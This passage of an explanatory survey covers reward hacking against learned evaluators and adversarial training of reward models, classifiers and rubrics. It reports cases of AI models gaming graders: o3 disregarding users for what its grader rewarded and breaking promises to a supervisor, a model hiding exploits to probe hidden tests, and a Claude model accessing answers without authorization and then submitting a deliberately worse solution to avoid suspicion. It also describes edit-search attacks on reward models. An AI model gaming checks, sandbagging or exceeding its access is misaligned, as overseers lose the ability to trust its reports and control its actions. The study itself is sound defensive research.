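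For the protein, most methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, so the task barely separated them. Two older search methods scored 0.254 and 0.054, far below the 0.789 of the best protein already measured. These scores come from a learned model of fluorescence, not a laboratory, so a sequence that both the predictor and the scoring model wrongly rated highly would count as a success. Each method also submits 128 designs and keeps only the best score, so 127 bad proteins don't lower its result. That is reasonable for an engineer who can afford to build all 128, but it hides most of the errors that the search exploited.

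### Pictures that score too well

An image generator of the diffusion type starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Developers can train it to please a reward model that scores finished pictures. Pixels can change by small amounts, unlike the tokens in a text, so the gradient of the score can pass through the picture and into the generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_\theta) = \Big(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_x r(x_\theta)$$

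The last factor is the kind of gradient an image attacker uses to alter one picture, but the developer uses it to change how the generator draws every picture. Kevin Clark and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on differentiable rewards in 2023. Other methods use reinforcement learning and need only the reward scores.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, describe how an image generator trained too far with reinforcement learning repeats a few high-scoring patterns, so different pictures have similar backgrounds and layouts. It also exaggerates local details, and its pictures may stop matching the request, for instance by showing the right objects but the wrong number of them.

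They compared seven methods by using each to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, until its score from an aesthetic reward model was close to 6.0. They then measured 12 other metrics covering preference (scores from other models of what people like), fidelity, diversity and visual richness. The table gives some of the results. Image distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections of pictures. The table gives no distance for the untrained generator, so the distance is apparently measured from that generator's own pictures.

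| Method | Aesthetic score (the training reward) | ImageReward (preference) | HPSv2 (preference) | Image distance (lower is better) | LPIPS (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.514 | 0.916 | 0.280 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| B2Diff | 6.029 | 0.965 | 0.279 | 53.3 | 0.647 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 5.967 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

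All seven methods raised the aesthetic score by about half a point and lowered the HPSv2 score, though sometimes only slightly. They differed much more in their other effects. TDPO and B2Diff reached nearly the same aesthetic score, so a developer who watched only the training reward couldn't have told them apart, but TDPO's pictures ended up almost twice as far from the starting collection and were much less varied.

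Yan and colleagues' method applies the reward only in the middle of the noise-removal process. In the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise, it rewards the generator for moving away from that noise. In the late steps, it penalizes the squared distance between the picture and the one the generator would have made for the same prompt before this training. Like an input budget, this gives each picture a starting point to stay close to, but it is a penalty and not a strict limit.

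The comparison slightly favours Yan and colleagues' method, because its aesthetic score rose by 0.45 points while TDPO's rose by 0.56, and further optimization generally does more damage. Other measurements of pictures made with their method also began to decline at aesthetic scores of about 7. Most of the preference measures are learned models too, so a picture could get misleadingly high scores from several of them at once. Yan and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pictures from larger generators trained on a different reward, and people usually preferred those made with their method.

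## How a trained policy differs from a human attacker

The ring attack on KataGo came out of a long training run, but the trained opponent rarely beat another Go program, Leela Zero. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a Go player on the research team adapted the attack by trial and error in only a few games and could then often beat Leela Zero. Adapting the trained opponent by further training would probably have taken far more games.

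The table compares a person attacking a learned evaluator with a policy that developers train against one in the usual way.

| | Human attacker | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One chosen failure, such as getting a particular message past a spam filter | A high average score over many prompts |
| Knowledge of the evaluator | Anything from its scores alone to its full weights | Usually only the scores of the policy's own outputs |
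| Queries | Often thousands for a single input | A few per prompt, but hundreds of thousands in total |
| Starting point | Any input the attacker can submit | Outputs that the reference policy already produces |
| After a success | The attacker can stop | Training makes the same trick more common |
| What the defender controls | Access to the evaluator, at most | The length of training, the learning rate, what the policy sees, and a log of every query |

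### Queries and knowledge

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback as an adaptive adversary. The paper also reports direct attacks on reward models, so the policy's budget can be compared with that of the direct attacks.

The direct attack starts from an answer that people rejected and edits it until it outscores the preferred answer to the same prompt. Each round scores 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16 to edit further. The search can run for up to 512 rounds, which takes 131,072 scores for one answer. With crude edits, such as inserting, deleting and swapping characters or words, the attack succeeded on 93.3% of 300 rejected answers against an ordinary reward model. It needed 98 rounds on average, or about 25,000 scores per answer.

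Their training runs made far fewer queries per prompt. Each update used 128 prompts with four responses to each, and the run went through the prompts once. A warm-up of about 32 updates made up 5% of the run, so the run had about 640 updates and scored about 330,000 responses. The direct attack could use roughly that many queries on two or three answers.

A human attacker may also know more about the evaluator than a trained policy does. FAR.AI, which published the 2023 analysis, distinguishes black-box attackers, who have only a general idea of how the evaluation works, from gray-box attackers, who can query the evaluator, and white-box attackers, who have its weights and source code. A chatbot in training is closest to a gray-box attacker, but it has less access than a person would, because the scores normally don't appear in its input and affect it only through weight updates. Image generators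 trained through the reward model's gradient are an exception. FAR.AI also warns against relying on secrecy, since researchers have fooled many systems they had never queried.

### Errors that training finds and misses

Suppose a reward model overrates a certain phrase, and the starting policy uses that phrase in one answer out of 10,000. If the error occurs on every prompt, a run like Tamber and colleagues' samples the phrase about 33 times and can reinforce it each time. If the error occurs on only one prompt, the run samples four answers to that prompt, and the probability that any of them contains the phrase is about one in 2,500.

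Training a policy against a reward model favours common, systematic errors over large but rare ones, because it optimizes the average score. In a run with 82,000 prompts, an exploit that adds 10 points on one prompt raises the average by about 0.0001, while a habit that adds a tenth of a point on every prompt raises it by 0.1. A human attacker who wants the model to fail on that one prompt doesn't care about the average and can try 25,000 queries on it.

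A trained policy usually starts its search from fluent text, whereas a person can submit gibberish on the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues had to scramble their attacker's tokens to start the search outside fluent text. An ordinary training run is more likely to exaggerate something the policy already does occasionally, such as writing long answers or flattering the user.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example from a commercial product. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of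 the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI doesn't explain how the signal worked, but it was presumably a learned evaluator because it scored style.

The direct attacks described above would probably not have revealed this problem. They succeed when a bad answer outscores a good one, and mentioning a goblin does not make a good answer bad. The error mattered because it was slight and consistent, and training had many opportunities to reinforce it.

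A classifier that survives a training run may still have isolated errors that an outside attacker could find, because training did not push the policy to search for them. The line between isolated and shared errors depends on the amount of training, because a run that scored 100 times as many responses would sample shared errors that are 100 times rarer.

### Successes that stay in the weights

A person who gets one message past a filter can stop there, reuse the trick or publish it, but the message doesn't by itself change what anyone else sends. When a policy is trained against the filter, a success makes similar outputs more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and training reinforces them again.

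Zhang and colleagues' attacker is an extreme example. After training, it produced high-scoring gibberish for nearly every test prompt without further search, even though the test prompts came from a different collection than the training prompts.

OpenAI's training rewarded creature words only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but their use rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI points out that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays within the condition that produced it. Developers may also reuse model-written answers as examples in later training, which makes the habit more common.

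### What the defender controls

The developer decides how long the run lasts and how much each update can change the policy. Tamber and colleagues trained their larger chatbot for one pass through the prompts, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and a KL penalty, and plotted the average reward and the divergence per token throughout. A low learning rate mostly delays a trick from taking over, because the trick has to succeed more times first. Zhang and colleagues' attack still succeeded at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, though with the KL penalty off.

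Developers can log every query a policy makes to the evaluator during training, but defenders against outside attackers rarely have such a log. An outside attacker can search against a copy of the evaluator, in which case the defender sees only the finished attack. OpenAI traced why the words "goblin" and "gremlin" appeared in its model's outputs by comparing training outputs that contained either word with outputs from the same task that contained neither, then checking which reward signal preferred the outputs with those words.

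The developer can also stop the run, return to an earlier saved copy of the weights and repair the evaluator, whereas a human attacker who has found a weakness will remember it. But a rollback helps only if the developer notices the problem in time. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in the November after GPT-5.1's launch. It retired the Nerdy personality in March, after launching GPT-5.4, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Training of GPT-5.5 began before OpenAI found the cause, and that model had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress it. The search was easier because "goblin" is a conspicuous word, and a tendency to sound more certain than the evidence allows would be much harder to find in a log.

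FAR.AI describes a less obvious limit on the developer's control. A developer who has spent heavily on a system is unlikely to discard it after one failed check, and will probably change the training and try again. Each new attempt gives the system another chance to pass by exploiting the check. Whether the developer's control makes a robust evaluator unnecessary is disputed, and a later section on correcting the evaluator during training covers this.

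### Ability and incentive across alignment methods

Many plans for aligning an AI system use a second model, such as a learned evaluator, to train or check the main one. FAR.AI calls this second model a helper. It rated several of these plans by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the helper, and it calls the ratings subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
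|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning and imitation have the same rating for ability, so the difference in risk comes from the incentive. Imitation learning trains a policy on a set $D$ of prompts and demonstrations by solving

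$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Every response $y$ in this formula comes from the demonstrations. The formula does not reward responses that the policy invents, and any probability the policy gives them leaves less for the demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates $y$, so it can gain from the evaluator's errors. FAR.AI concludes that exploiting the helper is part of the main system's training objective, even if the system has no such aim.

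The closest thing to reward hacking in imitation is overfitting to the demonstrations, which FAR.AI considers fairly benign. The risk is still higher than low because the trained system might develop its own goals. Imitation also stops improving once it reaches roughly human performance.

The low rating for incentive depends on the quality of the demonstrations. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised training data. Supervised training is a form of imitation, so a policy can pick up a habit that another policy learned from a faulty reward, without training against that reward.

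Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided. It gets the same ratings as a reward model because the main system still trains on the overseer's verdict. Iterated distillation and amplification starts with an imitator and lets it consult copies of itself on harder questions. FAR.AI rates the imitator's incentive to mislead its copies as low because it has reason to avoid questions that would do so. Its ability to mislead them is high because it is well placed to identify its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread through the chain of questions.

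An auditing tool gives the main system no training signal, so the system should have little incentive to fool it. But if the developer uses the audit results to abort a run or change its settings, this indirectly creates some optimization pressure to fool the tool. FAR.AI compares this to researchers who overfit to a test set by checking it too often.

These ratings cover whole methods, with no way to check them for a particular run. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure comes closer to such a check for a single trick. Ability roughly corresponds to how often the policy produces the trick, and incentive to how often the judge accepts it.

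### Policies that reason about their grader

The comparison so far assumes that a policy finds a grader's mistakes by trial and error. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also work out what its grader probably rewards, as a person would. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward out of habit, without representing the grader, is not reward-seeking under this definition.

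The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run, before any safety training. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number but a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. In another, the model added unrelated text-processing code because a hidden grading script in its workspace checked for it. The researchers chose these transcripts by hand, but on their tests for reward-seeking, the checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

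A policy that reasons about what its grader checks can find grader errors that trial and error would miss. Suppose an exploit appears by chance in one answer out of a billion. A run of 330,000 responses then has about a 0.03% chance of sampling it. But if one response in 1,000 includes a guess about what the grader checks, and a tenth of those guesses are right and lead the model to use the exploit, it appears in one answer out of 10,000, or about 33 times in the run. Training can easily reinforce this kind of guessing because it is common and earns reward on many prompts, even when each exploit it leads to is isolated.

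To measure how far behaviour depends on such beliefs, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers some behaviour $f$ and another party $D$, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy shows $f$, the measure is

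$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \mathrm{logit}\, R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two preferences must conflict because a well-meaning model might otherwise write code in the grader's preferred style on the assumption that users like it too. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may recognize that it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted code in the style that users preferred.

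They first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then gave two o3 checkpoints a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking its promise to a supervisor to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta_f$ |
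|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The model's belief about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 68 in the late checkpoint and about 2 in the early one. In the late checkpoint, the main effect came from the documents describing a grader that rewards honesty, since the model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading the other set. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises, and the researchers suspect that documents about honesty make honesty more salient in general. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average over the run, but the strength of the trend varied.

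Training a model to exploit tests had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained this way shifted by 86.

A policy can reason about its grader without managing to exploit it. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that reasoning about rewards and oversight, which they call metagaming, increased during the same o3 run, even on a task where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. But successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments, and the model's guesses about the grader could be wrong. For example, a model might recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. A human attacker can check such a guess by submitting an input and reading the score, but a policy usually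 gets no score back within an attempt, so a mistaken belief can last until training corrects it.

Some models do gather information about their evaluation while they work. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A policy that only maximized its score would have submitted the perfect one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been mainly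 interested in how their evaluation was scored. That finding concerns the agents' motive, not errors in a learned evaluator.

Such behaviour weakens the developer's advantages. Keeping the grader's code out of the workspace removes an easy source of information, but a model can still guess how the grader works from what it learned in earlier training. The log is also less useful if the model's reasoning doesn't appear in it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

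Later training can make this harder to detect. On a test in which the model can falsify a log, the share of o3 transcripts with metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of the capabilities run to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or just stopped writing the reasoning down. On another test, in which the model can claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

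How closely such a policy resembles a human attacker also depends on why it seeks the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking terminal if approval is the policy's final goal, and instrumental if approval protects another objective, such as avoiding modification. Their measure doesn't distinguish the two. A terminal reward-seeker has no goal apart from the evaluator's verdict, so in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms its own goal $G_{A_0}$ is still close to zero. An instrumental one has a goal that would remain without the evaluator, like Enron's interest in profit, so its exploits would be adversarial Goodhart in the full sense. It would also have a reason to behave well while the developer could still roll it back.

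## Adversarial training and ensembles for evaluators

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the evaluator before a training run begins and retrains it on the inputs the attack finds. Nobody has graded these inputs, which is the label problem described earlier. The adversarial training methods in this section differ mainly in what they use in place of the missing grades. Ensembles need no new labels, because they combine several evaluators in the hope that each makes different mistakes.

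### An injury classifier attacked by people

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used labels from paid workers on a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. Each missed injury represented a catastrophe, so worst-case performance mattered more than average performance.

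They trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. They submitted a story when they thought it contained an injury and the classifier gave that less than a 5% chance.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten attacks. The researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
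3. Contractors wrote another 4,904 examples with a tool that listed replacement words by how far each would lower the classifier's score. It also highlighted the words with the largest gradients.

People labelled every example, and the researchers counted "Unsure" as injurious.

Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes. The training made no visible difference on ordinary stories, where the original and final versions each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences, but two misses are too few to reveal a modest change in either direction. Both versions were extremely cautious. The final one rejected any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of being injurious. This removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people liked the filtered stories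 about as much as the unfiltered ones.

Normal use of the filter puts little optimization pressure on the classifier, because the story generator only proposes sentences until the classifier accepts one. If the classifier accepts 40% of the proposals for a prompt, filtering makes no sentence more than 2.5 times as likely. The longer attack times therefore measure resistance to deliberate attacks, and the failure rate on random samples matters more for normal use.

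Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later called the tone of the original announcement too positive. The team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but the training had not even reduced the failure rate on random samples. Blatant failures also remained. In about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher wrote a sentence that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with phrases about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

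Redwood Research offers several explanations, which it calls informed speculation. The contractors had to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the story, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a character hinting at a killing the day before. The classifier never trained on anything as blatant as the exploding eyes. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of attacks, and many contractors reused the same simple tricks. The classifier may have learned to recognize the style of those attacks. If so, much of the measured gain would not extend to injuries written in other ways.

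The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out examples written with the tool as harmless, although people had labelled most such examples injurious. Because of choices like these, Redwood Research does not count the project as evidence that adversarial training fails.

### Adv-RM: searching for responses that reward models dispute

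Paying people to write and label attacks is slow. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated both jobs with a method called Adv-RM. It needs the reward model under attack, $R_1$, and another reward model, $R_2$, which the researchers scale so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A policy then learns to write responses that $R_1$ scores highly and $R_2$ scores badly. Its reward is

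$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to an ordinary chatbot's answers to the same prompt, and the constant $C$ is meant to ensure that falling below the threshold is always worse than staying above it. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1 on $R_1$ and −2 on $R_2$ earns 21, while a response that scores 2 on both earns −18. The attacker therefore gains far more by lowering $R_2$ than by raising $R_1$, as long as $R_1$ stays above the threshold.

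The rest of the method turns these responses into training data:

1. Keep a response only if $R_1$ puts it above the threshold and the gap $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
2. Pair it with an ordinary response to the same prompt that $R_1$ scores above average, and label the ordinary response as the better one.
3. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
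4. Attack the new model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

No human grades the responses. The labels rest on the assumption that a response is bad if it is very unlike ordinary ones and a second reward model gives it a very low score. Conservative objective models for engineering designs rely on a cruder assumption, since they lower the score of any design the search finds.

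Bukharin and colleagues checked the assumption by attacking three leading reward models and asking people to compare each attack with an ordinary response. People preferred the ordinary response in all the sampled attacks on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, in 83% of those on Llama-Nemotron 70B and in 79% of those on Nemotron 340B. If retraining data had the same error rate as the Nemotron 340B attacks, about one label in five would be wrong or doubtful. An LLM judge would be a poor substitute for people here, since Llama 405B judged only 24% of the Llama-Nemotron attacks successful.

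Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron gave them to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks on one of the Nemotron models did not transfer to the other.

The parts of the attack depend on one another. In an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, the full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts under a strict definition, which required a gold score in about the bottom 2.5% for ordinary responses. The rate was 73% without the filter, 16% with the two reward models weighted equally, and zero without the threshold.

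The more important test was policy training, which used 8-billion-parameter reward models, much smaller than the ones that were attacked. Policies trained against the hardened models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the ordinary way. Their best scores were only slightly higher, so hardening mostly helped runs that continued too long. Rubric dropout showed the same pattern. Accuracy on RewardBench, a reward model benchmark, barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

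The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. They retested the hardened models with the same kind of attack that produced the training data, so the attack's failure after two rounds is weak evidence that the models would resist other searches.

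### Edits, insertions and a penalty on rising scores

Tamber and colleagues, whose direct attacks on reward models the previous section described, tested whether protection against one attack extends to others. They studied three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find passages for a search query, rerankers order those passages by relevance, and reward models grade responses. An attack clearly succeeds if it makes an irrelevant passage outrank a relevant one or a rejected response outscore the preferred one.

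Their attacks fall into two families. The first family edits a bad text bit by bit until it scores well:

- Simple edits swap, insert or delete characters and words.
- Gradient-guided swaps, from a method called HotFlip, use the model's weights to choose replacement tokens.
- Language-model swaps replace a word with one that a separate language model considers plausible in that position, so the result is easier to read.

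The other family of attacks inserts new material. One attack adds an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all. Another, which applies only to search, inserts the user's query into an irrelevant passage.

For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, the defence makes one change to each training text $y$ to get $y'$, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

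$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + w \,\max\big(0,\; r_\phi(x,y') - r_\phi(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the change raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If the score falls or stays the same, the penalty is zero. This squared hinge penalty doesn't require a grade for either text. It assumes only that scrambling a few characters or inserting an irrelevant sentence never improves a text, which is nearly always true. The method is limited because this assumption doesn't cover fluent responses that are wrong in new ways.

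The researchers compared this with two older methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) shifts the numerical representation of each token slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model on the result. Paraphrase training trains the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. The table shows the success rates of attacks on a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with each defence at a medium strength.

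| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
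| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against simple edits prevented more than a quarter of the successful simple edits but less than a tenth of the successful gradient-guided swaps. No defence stopped many of the language-model swaps, although combined training raised the average number of edits required from 49 to 83. Some of those swaps may produce reasonable text, so not every success is clearly an evaluator error.

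Transfer between the two families was worse for rerankers. Inserting an unrelated sentence raised an undefended reranker's score 21.1% of the time. After training against simple edits, the rate was 23.0%. Training against insertions reduced the rate to 0.2%, but gradient-guided swaps then succeeded every time, up from 97.9%. Testing each reranker only against the attack used in its training would have missed both failures.

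Combining the methods gave the broadest protection with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Averaged over two benchmarks, the small reward model scored 62.9 with combined training and 63.3 without it, and an 8-billion-parameter version scored 67.8 with it and 66.9 without it.

The measured protection depends heavily on how large a search the tester runs. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever with simple edits, scoring up to 8,192 versions of a passage under a smaller budget and up to 131,072 under a larger one.

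| Retriever | Success with the smaller budget | Success with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Strong training against simple edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

With the smaller search budget, adversarial training seems to stop 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but with the larger one it stops only 22%. These results are for a retriever, but the same problem would affect any test of a hardened reward model that searches less than the training run that will optimize against it.

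Size did not protect reward models against these attacks either. Simple edits fooled the 1, 3 and 8 billion parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 on 86%, 57% and 84% of attempts, respectively. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand policy training better. Both findings can be true if a larger model has fewer of the common errors that a policy exploits but still has isolated errors that an edit search can find. No experiment has tested that explanation on the same set of models.

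### What the hardened reward models did for Llama policies

The researchers then trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and hardened reward models. The policies trained on hardened models usually drifted less from their starting points. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, compared the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts, using a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives the results for reward models with medium-strength combined training.

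| KL penalty coefficient | Hardened reward model's policy preferred | Tie | Ordinary reward model's policy preferred | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | 0.10 |

Both advantages are statistically significant but small compared with the effect of reinforcement learning itself. The policies trained on the ordinary reward model beat the untrained chatbot by 0.29 and 0.21.

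Training the reward model at high strength gave no significant further gain. The high-strength version predicted ordinary preferences slightly worse but produced equally good policies, so Tamber and colleagues infer that its robustness compensated for the lower accuracy. Another reading is that resistance to garbled edits stops mattering fairly early, because a policy that starts from fluent prose rarely produces them.

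The lower drift could mean that the reward model is harder to exploit, or only that its score is harder to raise. The study compared the policies at the end of one pass through the prompts and didn't track gold quality during the run, so it can't show whether hardening delayed a decline.

### Process reward models and rubrics

In mathematics, some labels can be checked without people. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a generator to corrupt correct steps. The generator earns 1 point if the reward model accepts an incorrect step, 0 if the reward model catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct, which discourages harmless rewording. The reward model earns 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one.

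A fixed program decides whether a step is correct by comparing its wording, names, numbers, and order of operations with those of a reference solution. The generator can't flatter or persuade this program as it might an LLM judge, but the program could easily mark a valid alternative approach as wrong, and any mistakes it makes directly affect the reward model's training.

Training alternates between the generator and the reward model, with five updates to one while the other stays fixed. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps, and half come from current and earlier generators, so that it still detects the ways earlier generators fooled it. Both models have 8 billion parameters.

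The first test used the reward model to guide four larger language models through five sets of mathematics problems. The paper reports an average improvement of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival process reward model. One of the rival's printed averages, 72.6, can't be right, because a method the rival beat on four of the five sets has an average of 80.2. A plain average of the individual scores gives an improvement of about 2.3 points.

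The more relevant test used the score to train Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the policy's problem-solving accuracy, which is measured without any learned evaluator.

| Reward used in training | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Whether the final answer is correct | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Best rival process reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% |
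| Adversarially trained process reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% |

The policy gained 15 points on JEEBench, a collection of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which it would not have done if it had only learned to fool the reward model. But the results cover one training run per reward and include no curve showing whether accuracy would fall with more training. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited other process reward models on very hard problems, but the policy used was much smaller and could hardly earn reward by solving them.

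The hardened reward model still missed some errors, most notably theorems applied where their conditions aren't met. It accepted one solution in which a language model used the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate. The researchers suspect that their generator was too weak to produce such errors. Replacing the generator with a 13-billion-parameter model helped more than enlarging the reward model did, which supports that suspicion.

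Rubrics can also go through adversarial training before a policy uses them, in which case the training changes a list of written criteria instead of weights. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that rubrics written by language models often leave things out. For example, a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" might only check that the answer names Paris, and so give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia.

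The RubricArmor method has one language model write a response that contains a specific flaw but is meant to satisfy every criterion in a rubric. The attack counts only if the usual grader gives the response full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the flaw is present and serious. Another model then rewrites the rubric. The revision is kept if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the rest of the rubric still works. The process runs for up to seven rounds per prompt and stops early after three rounds in a row without a change.

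The finished rubrics were 77.1% accurate at identifying the better of two responses across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best rival method. The gain did not come from longer rubrics, as the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

It was important that the attacker write an actual flawed response. When it only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%, probably because some of the resulting criteria penalized good responses. When it wrote responses that met the rubric but did not try to make them bad, accuracy was 72.8%.

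Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts with each type of rubric. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some of the margins were small. On a length-corrected test judged by GPT-4.1, the 4-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 42.4% with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the best rival. The comparisons used finished policies, so they do not show when gold quality would start to fall.

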